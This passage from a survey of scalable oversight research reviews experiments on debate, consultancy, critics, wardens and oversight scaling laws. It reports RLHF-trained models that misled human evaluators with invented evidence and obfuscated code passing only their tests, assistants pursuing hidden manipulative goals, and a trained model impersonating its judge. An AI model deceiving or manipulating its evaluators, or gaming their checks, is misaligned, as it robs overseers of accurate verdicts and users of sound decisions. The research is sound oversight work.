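After the model was trained, the share of its outputs that evaluators accepted rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, while the share that was correct barely rose. In the first row, the evaluators did worse than chance. They were no less careful than before, since they used the full three minutes on the reading task both times and spent slightly longer testing the trained model's programs.

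The trained reading model invented more plausible evidence and stopped contradicting itself when it defended a wrong answer. The trained programming model wrote tangled, hard-to-read code, so evaluators relied on the three to five tests they wrote themselves, and its wrong programs could pass all of them. In one example, a program passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests. The untrained model's program for the same problem passed 58.3%, and evaluators easily found its fault because the code was clear.

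The same thing happened to the checker in the earlier worked example, but here the evaluators were real people. The students accepted 30% of wrong programs before training, and that rate no longer held afterwards. When Wen and colleagues rewarded correctness instead, the models became more accurate and misled evaluators far less often, so the flaw was in the reward. However, the models had only about seven billion parameters, which is tiny by current standards, and the evaluators had only a few minutes. More time might have helped the evaluators, but a stronger model might have misled them more effectively.

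Judges can also fail because they trust the model too much. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) asked people difficult questions about law, medicine and Lojban, a constructed language. They told participants that the model was right most of the time but not always, and chose the questions so that its answers were right on three out of four. In the first study, 192 people answered four questions each, discussed them with GPT-3.5 and answered again. Their accuracy rose from 55% to 71%, but they would have reached 75% by always accepting the model's original answer. Only 72 of the 192 ended up with the right answer to the one question that the model had originally answered wrong, and in 20 of those cases the model had switched to the right answer during the conversation.

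In the second study, 106 freelancers saw GPT-4's written answers to 48 questions and researched each question online for about 20 minutes. Half of them also received a list of points to check, written by GPT-4. Those with the list were right 73% of the time, and those without it 74%. Ten people who researched the questions without seeing any AI answers were also right 73% of the time. Online research made people more confident in GPT-4's answer even when it was wrong, and a bonus of $15 per correct answer in the second half of the study did not prevent this. Recchia and colleagues suggest that people who found support for any part of the answer came to trust all of it. The lists may have failed because many of the suggested checks were unhelpful. Experts thought only about 40% of them would help a non-expert.

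These results show why a judge's accuracy can be misleading. A judge who accepts every answer from a model that is right 75% of the time is also right 75% of the time. But this judge catches none of the false answers, and training on their judgments would reward false answers as much as true ones.

Recent models can also out-persuade skilled people. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, ran four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations, using models that included Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. In three of the experiments, people rated their agreement with a British policy position from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI, and rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. They chose the topics and did about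 eight hours of paid research, but the AI still shifted opinions by 6.0 points more than they did. After 43 of these debaters had practised against the AI and seen what it would have written in their place, it still shifted opinions by 4.1 points more than they did.

The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it writes. Its average reply was 294 words long and arrived in under a second, while the debaters took 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the experimenters limited the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, it was no more persuasive than the coached debaters. This also cut the number of checkable claims it made per conversation from about 37 to 12. Across all the groups, the total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims. People also seemed unable to tell when claims were false, since the share of a persuader's claims that were false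 had almost no correlation (0.05) with whether people felt that the persuader had lied or made things up.

In the fourth experiment, people could give some or all of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Professional fundraisers raised donations by 6.6 pence per person compared with a chat about something else, and the AI raised them by 21.3 pence. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again five to ten months later, the effects on opinions had mostly faded, and the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. This fading doesn't help oversight much, because a judge's verdict takes effect when the judge gives it.

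Policy positions cannot be checked against a correct answer, so these experiments cannot show whether the AI moved people away from the truth. They do suggest that a model rewarded for persuading people would learn to make more claims, whether or not they are true. A limit on message length would probably reduce the advantage of making more claims, but it would not make the claims more accurate.

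### Sandwiching

Testing an oversight technique requires judges who know less than the model and a way to check their judgments afterwards. In 2021, Ajeya Cotra proposed an experimental design called sandwiching, in which the model is more capable than a group of non-experts but less capable than a group of experts. The non-experts use the technique to try to get reliable work out of the model, without help from the experts. When the non-experts think they have succeeded, the experts evaluate the result. If it falls short, the researchers improve the technique and start again. They hope to find a technique that works on the first attempt, because with a superhuman model there would be no experts to correct them.

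Cotra's example is medical advice. A language model has learned a lot of medical research, but also many outdated or false claims. People with no medical training would try to get it to give only sound advice, without asking a doctor or consulting the medical literature, and doctors would then judge how well they had done.

Bowman and colleagues ran a simplified version in 2022. An answer key replaced the experts, and the participants could talk to the model but not retrain it. The model, a chat assistant with 52 billion parameters, was much weaker than current ones. One group answered exam questions from MMLU, a benchmark covering many school, university and professional subjects. The other group had five minutes to answer questions about stories of roughly 5,000 words, too long to read in that time. Each person answered 100 questions with the model and a different 100 without it.

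| | Exam questions | Timed reading |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone, best method | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| Person with model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Four people with model, weighted vote | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Published estimates for experts or untimed readers | 90.0% | 93.5% |

People using the model scored about ten points higher than the model alone. Those working on the stories often asked it for a quotation and checked it against the text. Those working on exam questions asked about each option separately, as a true-or-false question in a new conversation, to see whether the model contradicted itself.

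Some features of the experiment made success easier. Each group began with five people, and the researchers excluded one member of each who had done better alone than the model. Participants also saw the correct answer after every question, so they could learn which tactics worked. Nobody could give overseers of a superhuman model this feedback. Even with these advantages, when the weighted vote on an exam question reached the highest possible confidence, 99%, it was right only 81% of the time.

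Later analysis raises doubts about whether people were catching the model's errors. Recchia and colleagues found in the original data that people were less likely to answer an exam question correctly when they exchanged more than one message with the model. They suggest that participants may often have answered for themselves when they knew the answer and otherwise accepted the model's. Suppose a person knows 40% of the answers and guesses the rest from four options, for a score of 55%. If a model is right on 65% of questions, whether or not the person knows the answer, accepting its answers instead of guessing would raise the score to 40% + 0.6 × 65%, or 79%. The pair would beat both the person and the model without the person noticing any of the model's mistakes. The pair would no longer beat the model once the model knew everything the person knew. This explanation doesn't account for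 the results on the stories, where people could check quotations against the text.

### Debate

The first experiments on debate with human judges found no benefit. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), people who knew a long passage wrote one argument for the right answer to a question and one for a wrong answer. People who had not read the whole passage were no more accurate with both arguments than without them. Real debaters reply to each other, so *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) added a round of counter-arguments. People again did about as well without the arguments as with them.

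A year later, debate did help in an experiment on the same type of question. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, recruited 19 people as debaters and judges, including 12 students from New York University's debate team. Two debaters who could read a science fiction story argued for different answers to a question about it. The judge could see only their arguments and short quotations from the story, which the experiment's website marked as genuine. After each round, the judge could question the debaters, state a probability for each answer, and either continue or stop. In consultancy, a single speaker argued for an assigned answer, which was wrong half the time, and had twice as much space as each debater. The experimenters also repeated both protocols with GPT-4 in place of the human debaters and consultants.

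They scored judges by

$$S = \log_2 p - 0.05\,t$$

where $p$ is the final probability given to the right answer and $t$ is the number of times the judge chose to continue. A judge who says 50-50 at once scores −1. Being 99% sure of the right answer costs almost nothing, but being 99% sure of the wrong one costs 6.6 points, so the score punishes misplaced confidence.

| Protocol | Sessions | Judge accuracy | Average score |
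|---|---|---|---|
| Human debate | 154 | 84% | −0.89 |
| Human consultancy | 96 | 74% | −1.24 |
| GPT-4 debate | 87 | 78% | −1.20 |
| GPT-4 consultancy | 76 | 80% | −1.16 |

Judges were right significantly more often in human debates than in human consultancies, and the debates were about a third shorter. Human debate was the only protocol in which the average judge scored better than one who refused to decide. But when judges of human debates were at least 95% confident, they were right only 88% of the time.

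In the 2023 experiment, unlike the earlier ones, the debates had no fixed length, the judge took part, and many of the debaters were experienced. Parrish and colleagues had compared arguments with no arguments, while Michael and colleagues compared debate with consultancy. Without any help, the 2023 judges would have had to guess, since they could not see the story and nearly always began close to 50-50. The experiments did not test these differences one at a time, so they cannot show which mattered most.

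Longer debates might have prevented some of the judges' mistakes. In a quarter of the debates that misled the judge, the judge had stopped after one round, before either side could answer the other's argument. In 46% of all the debates that misled the judge, the honest debater had failed to use important evidence, which a better debater might have used. In consultancy, by contrast, 52% of mistakes happened because the judge could not get the crucial evidence out of a dishonest consultant. More skilled consultants would presumably hide it even better.

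Michael and colleagues therefore expect debate to improve and consultancy to get worse as the speakers become more skilled. Their results are consistent with this, but they compared only two levels of skill, GPT-4 and the human debaters, and the difference between GPT-4 and human debates was not statistically significant. They also added consultancy and GPT-4 partway through the experiment, by which time some participants had changed.

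GPT-4 was bad at deceiving judges in this setting. Judges were right 87% of the time when it argued for the wrong answer as a consultant, compared with 74% when it argued for the right one. Dishonest human consultants deceived judges 40% of the time. More recent models have been more persuasive than champion debaters, so the lack of a difference between GPT-4 debate and GPT-4 consultancy is weak evidence of how the two protocols would compare with newer models.

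The judges in the earlier experiments had no reason to care which answer was right. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) tested debate on claims about COVID-19, for example that homemade cloth masks block fewer aerosols than surgical masks. Experts had already checked the claims against scientific papers. Half of the 68 judges held mainstream views about the disease, and half were sceptical of those views. GPT-4o, a later model than the one in the 2023 experiment, played the debaters and the consultant, and could cite reference sources. In each of 448 debates and 448 consultancies, the judge gave a verdict before and after three rounds.

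| Judges | Debate, before | After | Consultancy, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mainstream views | 64.2% | 71.1% | 63.4% | 55.9% |
| Sceptical views | 62.0% | 69.0% | 59.3% | 64.3% |
| All | 63.2% | 70.1% | 61.4% | 60.0% |

Debate raised accuracy by about seven points in both groups. Mainstream judges were 15 points more accurate after debate than after consultancy, but about half of this difference arose because consultancy made them less accurate. Among sceptical judges, the difference between the protocols was under five points and not statistically significant.

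In 140 consultancy sessions, a judge started with the right answer and GPT-4o, the only adviser, argued for the wrong one. Only 49% of these judges still had the right answer at the end. In debate, where an opponent challenged the false argument, mainstream judges abandoned a correct answer in 8.6% of sessions, compared with 22.9% in consultancy.

A consultant that argues for the wrong answer half the time is a weak baseline if the model's own answers are usually right. In open consultancy, the model argues for whichever answer it thinks is correct. If it is right 90% of the time, a judge who always agrees with it will be right more often than the judges in the 2023 debates. Recchia and colleagues wrote in 2025 that they knew of no published test with human judges and a modern frontier model in which a protocol beat open consultancy.

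This is a fair objection to any claim that debate makes people more accurate overall. It matters less if the purpose is to catch an untrustworthy model's false answers, because a judge who always agrees with the model catches none of them. In the first confirmation-bias study, half of the participants read arguments for both answers before talking to the model. They were not significantly more accurate overall, but they did better on the questions the model got wrong, which are the ones that matter for a checker. The researchers had not planned this analysis in advance.

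### Critics and wardens

Critique gives the judge less to read than debate does. Saunders and others (2022) tested critique, and McAleese and others (2024) applied it to bugs in code that language models had written. Wen and colleagues note that Saunders and others included subtle, misleading errors in their tests, whereas most research on helping evaluators has not. Such errors matter most here because Wen and colleagues' own models learned to make them through RLHF.

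A critic can also report faults that don't exist. A judge who believes a false complaint will reject good work, and a judge who has seen many false complaints may start to ignore true ones. To find out whether a critic helps, experimenters therefore have to measure how it affects judges' decisions on both sound and flawed work.

*LLM Wardens* (Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues, 2026) tested wardens, which are language models that follow a person's conversation with an AI assistant and privately warn the person of possible manipulation. A warden cannot block or change the assistant's messages. In the experiment, 120 people each made four decisions with an assistant's help: choosing between two job candidates, picking an investment fund, recommending a business strategy and deciding how much access to their files a coding agent should have. In two of the four conversations, the assistant had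 a hidden goal, such as getting the person to hire the weaker candidate. Half of the experiment's conditions included a warden.

The assistant achieved its hidden goal 65.4% of the time without a warden and 30.4% of the time with one. The warden, Gemini 2.5 Flash, was a weaker model than the assistant, Gemini 3 Flash, so a critic may not need to be as capable as the model it monitors. The warden's effect was large for investments, file access and business strategy, but for hiring it was about half as large and not statistically significant.

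The warden also raised false alarms. When the assistant had no hidden goal, people with a warden made the right decision 8.6 percentage points less often. In the hiring task, the warden often mistook ordinary discussion of candidates' strengths and weaknesses for manipulation. Some of the drop came from less serious mistakes. In the file task, for example, people tended to offer the agent a few specific files instead of refusing to help it.

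Whether a warden is worth having depends on how common manipulation is. If 5% of 1,000 conversations involved a manipulative assistant, then at the rates in the experiment the warden would prevent about 18 bad decisions in those 50 conversations and cause about 82 in the other 950. If all bad decisions were equally harmful, the warden would do more good than harm only if more than about 20% of assistants were manipulative. The threshold is lower if manipulation does more damage than a false alarm, for example by giving an attacker access to someone's files.

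The adversary was an ordinary model instructed to pursue a hidden goal, and it had no training in getting past the warden. A model that had learned which arguments the warden ignores would probably succeed more often. The warden also works only if people trust it, and participants rated their trust in it at 3.9 out of 5 on average. A misaligned warden would have a good opportunity to use that trust to mislead them.

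### From one verdict to a training signal

Nearly all of these experiments measure how well a person judges something a model or another person has already written. A checker at inference time has the same task, so the results apply fairly directly there. They are weaker evidence about training, because training changes the outputs the judge will see.

Suppose a speaker earns one point whenever the judge picks the speaker's answer. In the consultancy experiment, dishonest human consultants would have earned 0.40 on average. Honest ones would have earned about 0.88, given that judges were right 74% of the time overall and consultants were dishonest in about half of the sessions. In the human debates, honesty would have earned 0.84 and dishonesty 0.16. The agent score difference is then about 0.48 for consultancy and 0.68 for debate. Honesty scores higher than lying under both protocols, so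 on these averages either one might seem good enough for training.

But the averages describe only the lies that a few students thought of under a word limit, not those that training might produce. Of the studies here, only the one by Wen and colleagues measured human judges before and after a model had such training. The share of wrong answers that the judges accepted rose from about four in ten to about two in three. They had no opponent or critic to help them, so the study does not show how much a protocol would have slowed that rise.

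Most of the judges also lacked information rather than ability. A person who has not read a story can usually understand a quotation from it, and a quotation that settles the question removes the debater's advantage over the judge. Someone who cannot follow a proof gains much less from seeing another line of it. The programming students were closer to this second case. They had the whole program and could run it, yet after training they gave the wrong verdict 46% of the time.

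Michael and colleagues also raise the possibility that some dishonest debating strategy would reliably beat honest opponents, but that their debaters failed to find it or gave up too early. They could not settle this by rereading the transcripts, because they would have had to invent the better lie themselves and guess whether the judge would believe it. They think only AI debaters under strong pressure to win could search thoroughly enough to find such a strategy.

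## Experiments with weaker models as judges

Human judges are slow and expensive, so many researchers use a weaker language model to judge the work of more capable ones, much as a person would have to judge a superhuman model. This lets them run far more debates and repeat each one with a weaker or stronger judge. In their main experiments, they prompt existing models to play each role without training them for it.

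The judge has to be at a disadvantage to the other models, or it would need no help. Some experimenters let the other models read a text that the judge can't see. This disadvantage is easy to control, but a single quotation from the text can remove it. Others use a less capable model as the judge. This is closer to the real problem of overseeing superhuman AI, although the judge may already know many of the answers. A third method is to give the other models a tool that the judge lacks, such as a calculator.

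### Debates about a hidden story

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) adapted the 2023 experiment in which students debated. Two copies of a model argued over three rounds about a science fiction story that the judge could not read, and genuine quotations were again marked. The consultancy baseline was also the same, except that debate and consultancy transcripts were both limited to 900 words, so debate did not give the judge more to read.

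The debaters and consultants used best-of-N selection, a way to make a model more persuasive without training it. For each turn, GPT-4-Turbo wrote 16 arguments, and another copy of GPT-4-Turbo, which had not seen the story, chose the one most likely to convince a judge. The strongest model judge was also GPT-4-Turbo, so it was as capable as the debaters and consultants but did not have the story.

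| | Model judge | Human judges |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 48% | 60% |
| Consultancy | 54% | 78% |
| Debate | 76% | 88% |
| Judge who can read the story | 93% | 89% or more (estimate) |

Khan and colleagues chose their 21 human judges from 30 recruits for agreeing with one another and explaining their verdicts well. Selecting for correct answers would have required an answer key, which overseers of a superhuman model would not have. Debate beat consultancy whether or not the judges could ask questions during the session, and asking questions did not make judges of debates more accurate.

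Human judges also had a good sense of when they might be wrong. When Khan and colleagues excluded verdicts given with less than 75% confidence, 65% of the questions remained, and the human judges of debates were right on 94% of them. A developer could hold back any output that the judge is unsure about at inference time. The model judges, however, were overconfident. They also preferred longer arguments, sometimes believed quotations that weren't marked as verified, and sometimes changed their verdict when the two answers swapped places. Khan and colleagues therefore limited the length of arguments and had the models judge each debate in both orders.

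Their most important result for training concerns what happens as debaters get better at winning. They held a tournament between 20 debaters, made from four models with different amounts of selection and revision, and gave each an Elo rating. Under this system, the chance that a player rated $E_1$ beats one rated $E_2$ is

$$P = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(E_2 - E_1)/400}}$$

so a lead of 400 points means winning about 91% of the time. Every debater's rating was higher when it argued for true answers than for false ones, and the difference was larger for the more persuasive debaters. When copies of the same debater then argued against each other, judges were more accurate if the debater had a higher rating. In consultancy, selection for persuasiveness had the opposite effect and made judges less accurate. Khan and colleagues suggest that models trained with RLHF already argue well for true answers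 and badly for false ones, so a consultant has more to gain from better ways of defending a false answer.

This is encouraging because training by debate would also reward whatever arguments win. But choosing among 16 drafts puts mild pressure on a model to win, and choosing among 32 made GPT-4-Turbo no more persuasive. Models assigned to a false answer were also at a disadvantage because they often conceded.

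Judges were also less accurate without the marked quotations, because a liar could invent a different story. They were more accurate when debaters could present only quotations than when debaters could also make arguments. So the arguments helped the liar more than the honest debater, and much of debate's benefit came from evidence that the judge could trust.

### Debates in which the judge sees everything

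Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, tested whether debate still helps when the judge has the same information as the debaters. They used nine tasks with 128 questions each and made about five million model calls. In three tasks, the debaters could read an article that the judge could not see. In five others, on subjects such as mathematics, logic and graduate-level science, the judge saw everything the debaters saw. The ninth involved images, which the judge could also see. The debaters were copies of Gemini 1.5 Pro, and the judge was either the same model or one of three weaker ones.

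Debate beat consultancy on every task. Because consultancy with assigned answers is a weak baseline, Kenton and colleagues also compared debate with the judge answering alone. On tasks where the article was hidden from the judge, debate beat a judge answering alone but did not beat one that could read the article. On the other tasks, debate gave weaker judges a small advantage or none. More rounds, selection of the best arguments, worked examples and written reasoning by the judge all made little difference. Stronger debaters made judges more accurate, though by less than in earlier experiments.

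Kenton and colleagues write that strong evidence for debate would be judges doing clearly better with debate than unaided, or even matching judges who have the article. They report finding neither. They suspect that models have had little practice at judging, because developers train and test them mainly on answering questions directly. Training them to judge debates might help. A less hopeful explanation is that debate can make up for missing information but not for missing ability. In that case, the gain of 28 percentage points in Khan and colleagues' experiment would mostly reflect the value of finding evidence, and we could infer little from it about judges who lack ability.

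The 2024 study also let models choose which answer to argue for. In open consultancy, judges found the consultant equally convincing whether it had chosen the right answer or the wrong one. In open debate, one debater chose an answer and an opponent had to argue for the other. Judges accepted the first debater's answer slightly less often than in open consultancy when it was right, and much less often when it was wrong.

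Suppose a model chooses the right answer 90% of the time. In open consultancy, the judge accepts 90% of its answers, right or wrong. In open debate, the judge accepts 85% of the right ones and 50% of the wrong ones. The judge's accuracy is then nearly the same, 82% in consultancy and 81.5% in debate, but the protocols reward the model differently. If the model earns a point for each accepted answer, a right answer earns no more on average than a wrong one in consultancy, but 0.35 points more in debate.

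### Judge accuracy or the reward for honesty

Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues argue that judge accuracy is the wrong way to score an oversight protocol. They imagine a protocol called OpenTrust, in which a model chooses which answer to argue for and the judge always believes it. On a sample of school mathematics problems, Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose to argue for the right answer over 90% of the time, so an OpenTrust judge would be over 90% accurate. Few protocols with weak judges could match this accuracy, even though OpenTrust involves no oversight.

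Their agent score difference (ASD) compares two runs of a protocol. In the first, the model argues for the true answer, and $p_T$ is the probability that the judge gives that answer at the end. In the second, it argues for the false answer, and $p_F$ is the probability that the judge gives the false one. Then

$$\text{ASD} = \log p_T - \log p_F$$

If the judge believes a truthful model with probability 0.8 and a lying one with probability 0.6, ASD is $\log 0.8 - \log 0.6$, or about 0.29. OpenTrust scores zero because the judge believes the model completely whether it lies or tells the truth. A negative score means that the model does better by lying.

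The two probabilities come from separate runs, so they need not add up to one. They do add up to one in a debate between identical models that speak simultaneously, because the judge reads the same transcript whichever model is being scored. ASD and the judge's confidence in the true answer then rise and fall together, so the dispute over measures matters mainly when comparing debate with other protocols.

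Logarithms cause trouble when a probability is close to zero. A judge who believes the truth with probability 0.02 and the lie with probability 0.01 gives an ASD of 0.69, more than twice the score in the first example, although the judge hardly believes either. For their experiments, Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues use a version based on the Brier score, which adds up squared errors:

$$\text{ASD} = -\left[(p_T - 1)^2 + p_F^2\right] + \left[p_T^2 + (p_F - 1)^2\right]$$

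The squared probabilities cancel when the brackets are multiplied out, which leaves

$$\text{ASD} = 2(p_T - p_F)$$

This version is twice the difference between the two probabilities. A judge who always believes the truth and never believes a lie scores 2, the maximum. The example with 0.8 and 0.6 scores 0.4.

The experiment used 100 questions from GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems, with GPT-4o mini as the judge. The arguing models were Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.5 Haiku, each with and without a calculator, and DeepSeek-V3 without one. Claude 3.5 Sonnet also wrote a plausible wrong answer for each problem.

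| Protocol | ASD (maximum 2) | $p_T - p_F$ |
|---|---|---|
| Debate, four versions | 1.37 to 1.42 | 0.68 to 0.71 |
| Judge alone | 1.24 | 0.62 |
| One-sided argument | 1.23 | 0.61 |
| Consultancy, four versions | 0.28 to 0.37 | 0.14 to 0.18 |

In the second row, the judge answers without hearing the model, and the model earns more if its answer agrees with the judge's. The third row is a simple imitation of RLHF, in which the judge reads one argument and scores the answer. In consultancy, the judge also asks questions, which seem to have given a dishonest model more opportunities to mislead the judge. The number of turns in a debate made no significant difference, though longer debates might matter more on harder problems.

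In this sample, debate improved on the judge alone, but only modestly. Judging from the scores, GPT-4o mini gave the true answer an average probability of about 81% alone and about 85% after a simultaneous debate. The judge's average score alone can also hide questions where it starts out favouring the false answer. On any such question, the model gets a higher reward for agreeing with the judge, so training on this reward would teach the model to copy the judge's mistakes. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues propose looking at the lowest scores as well as the average in future.

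They call the experiment demonstrative, with one judge and only 100 questions. A more basic limit is that they created the dishonesty by prompting, and a model that had learned to lie for reward might lie far better.

### When a critic helps

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) examine when debate helps a weak judge. A proposer solves a problem, and a critic, a copy of the same model, says whether it agrees and why. The judge is a weaker model that sees the problem, the solution and the discussion. The baseline is open consultancy, where the proposer defends its solution without a critic.

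Their measure is macro-F1, which penalises a judge for approving everything. For right solutions, precision is the share of the judge's approvals that are correct, and recall is the share of right solutions that it approves. F1 combines them as $2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall} / (\text{precision} + \text{recall})$. Macro-F1 is the average of this figure and the equivalent one for wrong solutions. If 60.8% of solutions are right, a judge that approves everything is 60.8% accurate but has a macro-F1 of only 0.38.

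The researchers first tested five combinations of models and tasks, using programming problems and the visual puzzles of ARC-AGI-2. The online essay *When does debate help a weak judge?* (2026) later added mathematics. The table gives the macro-F1 of the judge, which is the second model named in each pair.

| Task | Stronger model / judge | Solution alone | Consultancy | Solution and one critique | Full debate |
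|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro / 3 Flash | 0.719 | 0.766 | 0.896 | 0.906 |
| Puzzles | Opus 4.6 / 4.5 | 0.621 | 0.615 | 0.761 | 0.773 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B / 35B | 0.661 | 0.692 | 0.846 | 0.833 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B / 20B | 0.789 | 0.777 | 0.773 | 0.791 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 0.729 | 0.741 | 0.752 | 0.739 |
| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-122B / 35B | 0.641 | 0.535 | 0.709 | 0.690 |
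| Mathematics | gpt-oss-120B / 20B | 0.750 | 0.682 | 0.727 | 0.746 |
| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 0.625 | 0.541 | 0.625 | 0.575 |

Debate was significantly better than consultancy in five of the eight rows, but it was clearly better than showing the judge the solution alone in only the four rows with the most capable pairs. In mathematics with gpt-oss, for example, debate beat consultancy by six points because the consultant's defence had made the judge worse, and debate did no better than the solution alone. This agrees with the 2024 result that the unaided judge is a harder baseline to beat than consultancy.

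Debate helped in only three of the five original combinations, even though the stronger model was better at checking solutions than at producing them in all five. In those three, the critic classified solutions better than the judge did from the solution alone. In the other two, the critic was no better, so the judge had nothing to learn from it. Where debate helped, the judges also nearly always worked through the problem themselves before giving a correct verdict. The gpt-oss judge, by contrast, did so in 67–82% of its correct verdicts without a critic but only 16–31% with one, because it tended to summarise the critic's opinion instead of checking it.

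A single critique gave nearly all of the benefit. In the three successful combinations, removing the later exchanges left 94–99% of verdicts unchanged. This suggests that a check at inference time could save compute by using only one solution, one critique and one verdict. A single critique may not be enough for training. When Kenton and colleagues trained a model by debate in 2026, a reply to the critic showed no advantage with their standard judge but did help when they weakened the judge.

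Most of the improvement came from the judge rejecting more wrong solutions. In the three successful combinations, it approved wrong solutions 7 to 10 percentage points less often than in consultancy, and rejected correct ones about as often. Approving wrong solutions is the more serious error in a training signal because it rewards the model for flawed work.

A reader of the essay pointed out that macro-F1 favours judges whose approvals and rejections are evenly balanced, even if they are guessing. If half the solutions are right, a judge who approves half at random scores 0.50, and one who approves 90% at random scores about 0.40. Elasky and colleagues replied that this effect would account for about one point of the 14-point difference in the first code row. Debate also beat consultancy on plain accuracy in the same five rows, by 2.5 to 10.9 percentage points. However, a simpler prompt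 for the judge halved the 14-point difference in the first code row.

The same reader objected that this protocol is hardly debate, because nobody is trying to win by opposing the proposer. This affects what the results can support. In the three successful combinations, the judge's macro-F1 was within three points of the critic's. A judge that checked every criticism carefully could produce this pattern, but so could one that copied the critic. The June essay's results point towards copying, since with the larger Qwen pair the judge's recall was 0.88 when the critic was right and 0.47 when it was wrong. A judge that copies an honest critic does well, but this is the same arrangement as OpenTrust, except that the judge trusts the critic instead of the proposer.

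Elasky and colleagues describe their condition as a hypothesis, because five combinations cannot separate the effect of the critic's advantage from that of the models' general ability. Developers can still use it as a test before they rely on a critic, by measuring on questions with known answers whether the critic beats the judge and whether the judge checks the critic's claims.

### Choosing among many attempts

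Better verdicts from a judge do not guarantee that a model trained on them will give better answers. Arcadia Alignment, a research group, tried to predict the effect of training by applying best-of-N selection to both the proposer and the critic. The group was interested in the accuracy of the selected solutions, not the judge's accuracy.

For each question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals to each critique, over 50,000 texts in all, at a cost of about $500. A weaker model judged every combination by giving a probability that the solution was right. Researchers could then calculate what would happen if the proposer kept the best-scoring of $n$ randomly drawn solutions and the critic kept the most damaging of $m$ critiques. If a pool has $N$ solutions and one of them ranks $r$-th from the bottom, the chance of selecting it is

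$$\left(\frac{r}{N}\right)^n - \left(\frac{r-1}{N}\right)^n$$

With 50 solutions, the judge's favourite has a 2% chance of being selected when $n=1$ and an 18% chance when $n=10$. Raising $n$ therefore imitates training, which also makes high-scoring behaviour more common. Each player has its own $n$, so researchers can increase the pressure on one without changing the other.

On programming problems, selecting solutions without a critic raised the judge's approval but lowered accuracy, so even this mild selection pressure led the judge to reward wrong programs. With a critic, selection improved accuracy, and adding a rebuttal improved it further. On visual puzzles from ARC-AGI-1, selection improved accuracy by about 20 percentage points even without a critic. On proofs in Lean, a critic helped but adding a rebuttal made results worse, and giving the proposer more time to think worked better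 than debate.

Selecting the most damaging critiques made no detectable difference compared with using a critic that had only been prompted. If this held under real training, developers could leave the critic fixed and train only the proposer, which would be simpler than training two competing models. But the main analysis covered 28 questions, too few to detect a small benefit, and the estimates became noisier as selection grew stronger. A fixed critic may also be adequate only until the proposer learns to exploit its weaknesses.

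The method cannot show whether that would happen, because it treats every question separately. A model trained with reinforcement learning can discover a trick on one question and reuse it on all the others, such as the comments impersonating the judge in the 2026 training experiment. Selection can also find only what is already in the pool. A kind of lie that makes up two in 10,000 outputs, as in the worked example of a checker used as a reward, would appear among 50 solutions about 1% of the time. A protocol that fails under selection is probably a poor choice for training, but one that passes may still fail in training. Arcadia Alignment describes good results under selection as necessary but not sufficient, and plans to compare them with full training runs.

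### Models that settle their own disagreements

In debate, a weak judge must decide between arguments that it may not understand. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) try to leave the judge less to decide. Two models start with different answers to a question. In each round, they look for the premise or step on which their disagreement depends (the crux), and then each model keeps its answer or adopts the other's. The discussion ends when they agree or run out of rounds, and the judge then reads it and gives a verdict. The idea comes from human mediation, where a mediator helps the parties reach agreement instead of ruling for one of them.

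On three sets of expert-level questions, judges were right 62.1% of the time on average, compared with 49.2% after a standard debate in which neither model could change its answer. The two models initially disagreed on every question, and at least one of them was right, so the figure for standard debate is about what a judge would get by choosing between their answers at random. The debate result supports the 2024 finding that debate does little to help a judge who lacks ability rather than information.

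The paper's theory explains the gain. Judges nearly always accept an answer the models agree on. If agreement is common, the judge's accuracy is therefore close to the share of discussions that end in agreement on the truth, and the judge's own ability has little effect. If both models settle on a false answer, which Jiang and colleagues call an agreement trap, the judge is very unlikely to notice.

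Jiang and colleagues assume that the models follow instructions and reason in good faith, and say that both protocols are vulnerable if a model is fundamentally dishonest. Disagreement resolution is a good way to combine the knowledge of two honest models, but it does less to train models to be honest or to catch false or harmful outputs. A liar could refuse to concede while an honest partner sometimes gave in, and a reward for agreement would favour the more stubborn model. The paper reports judge accuracy, which rises whenever well-meaning models help one another, so it cannot show whether a model would gain by lying. Measuring ASD would require a model that deliberately defended false answers.

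### How oversight changes with the capability gap

All of these experiments use judges that are only somewhat weaker than the models they oversee. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) try to describe how the chance of successful oversight falls as the capability gap grows. They treat oversight as a set of games between a Guard model that tries to catch bad behaviour and a Houdini model that tries to get away with it. Many pairs of models play each game, and every model receives one Elo rating as a Guard and another as a Houdini. The Elo formula uses these ratings to estimate the Guard's chance of winning.

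To relate skill at a game to general ability, they use ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare the answers of different models. They assume that skill in a game stays flat until a model is capable enough to play, then rises in a straight line, and finally levels off when there is nothing more to learn:

$$E(g) = \begin{cases} E_{\text{low}} & g \le g_1 \\ E_{\text{low}} + \alpha(g - g_1) & g_1 < g < g_2 \\ E_{\text{high}} & g \ge g_2 \end{cases}$$

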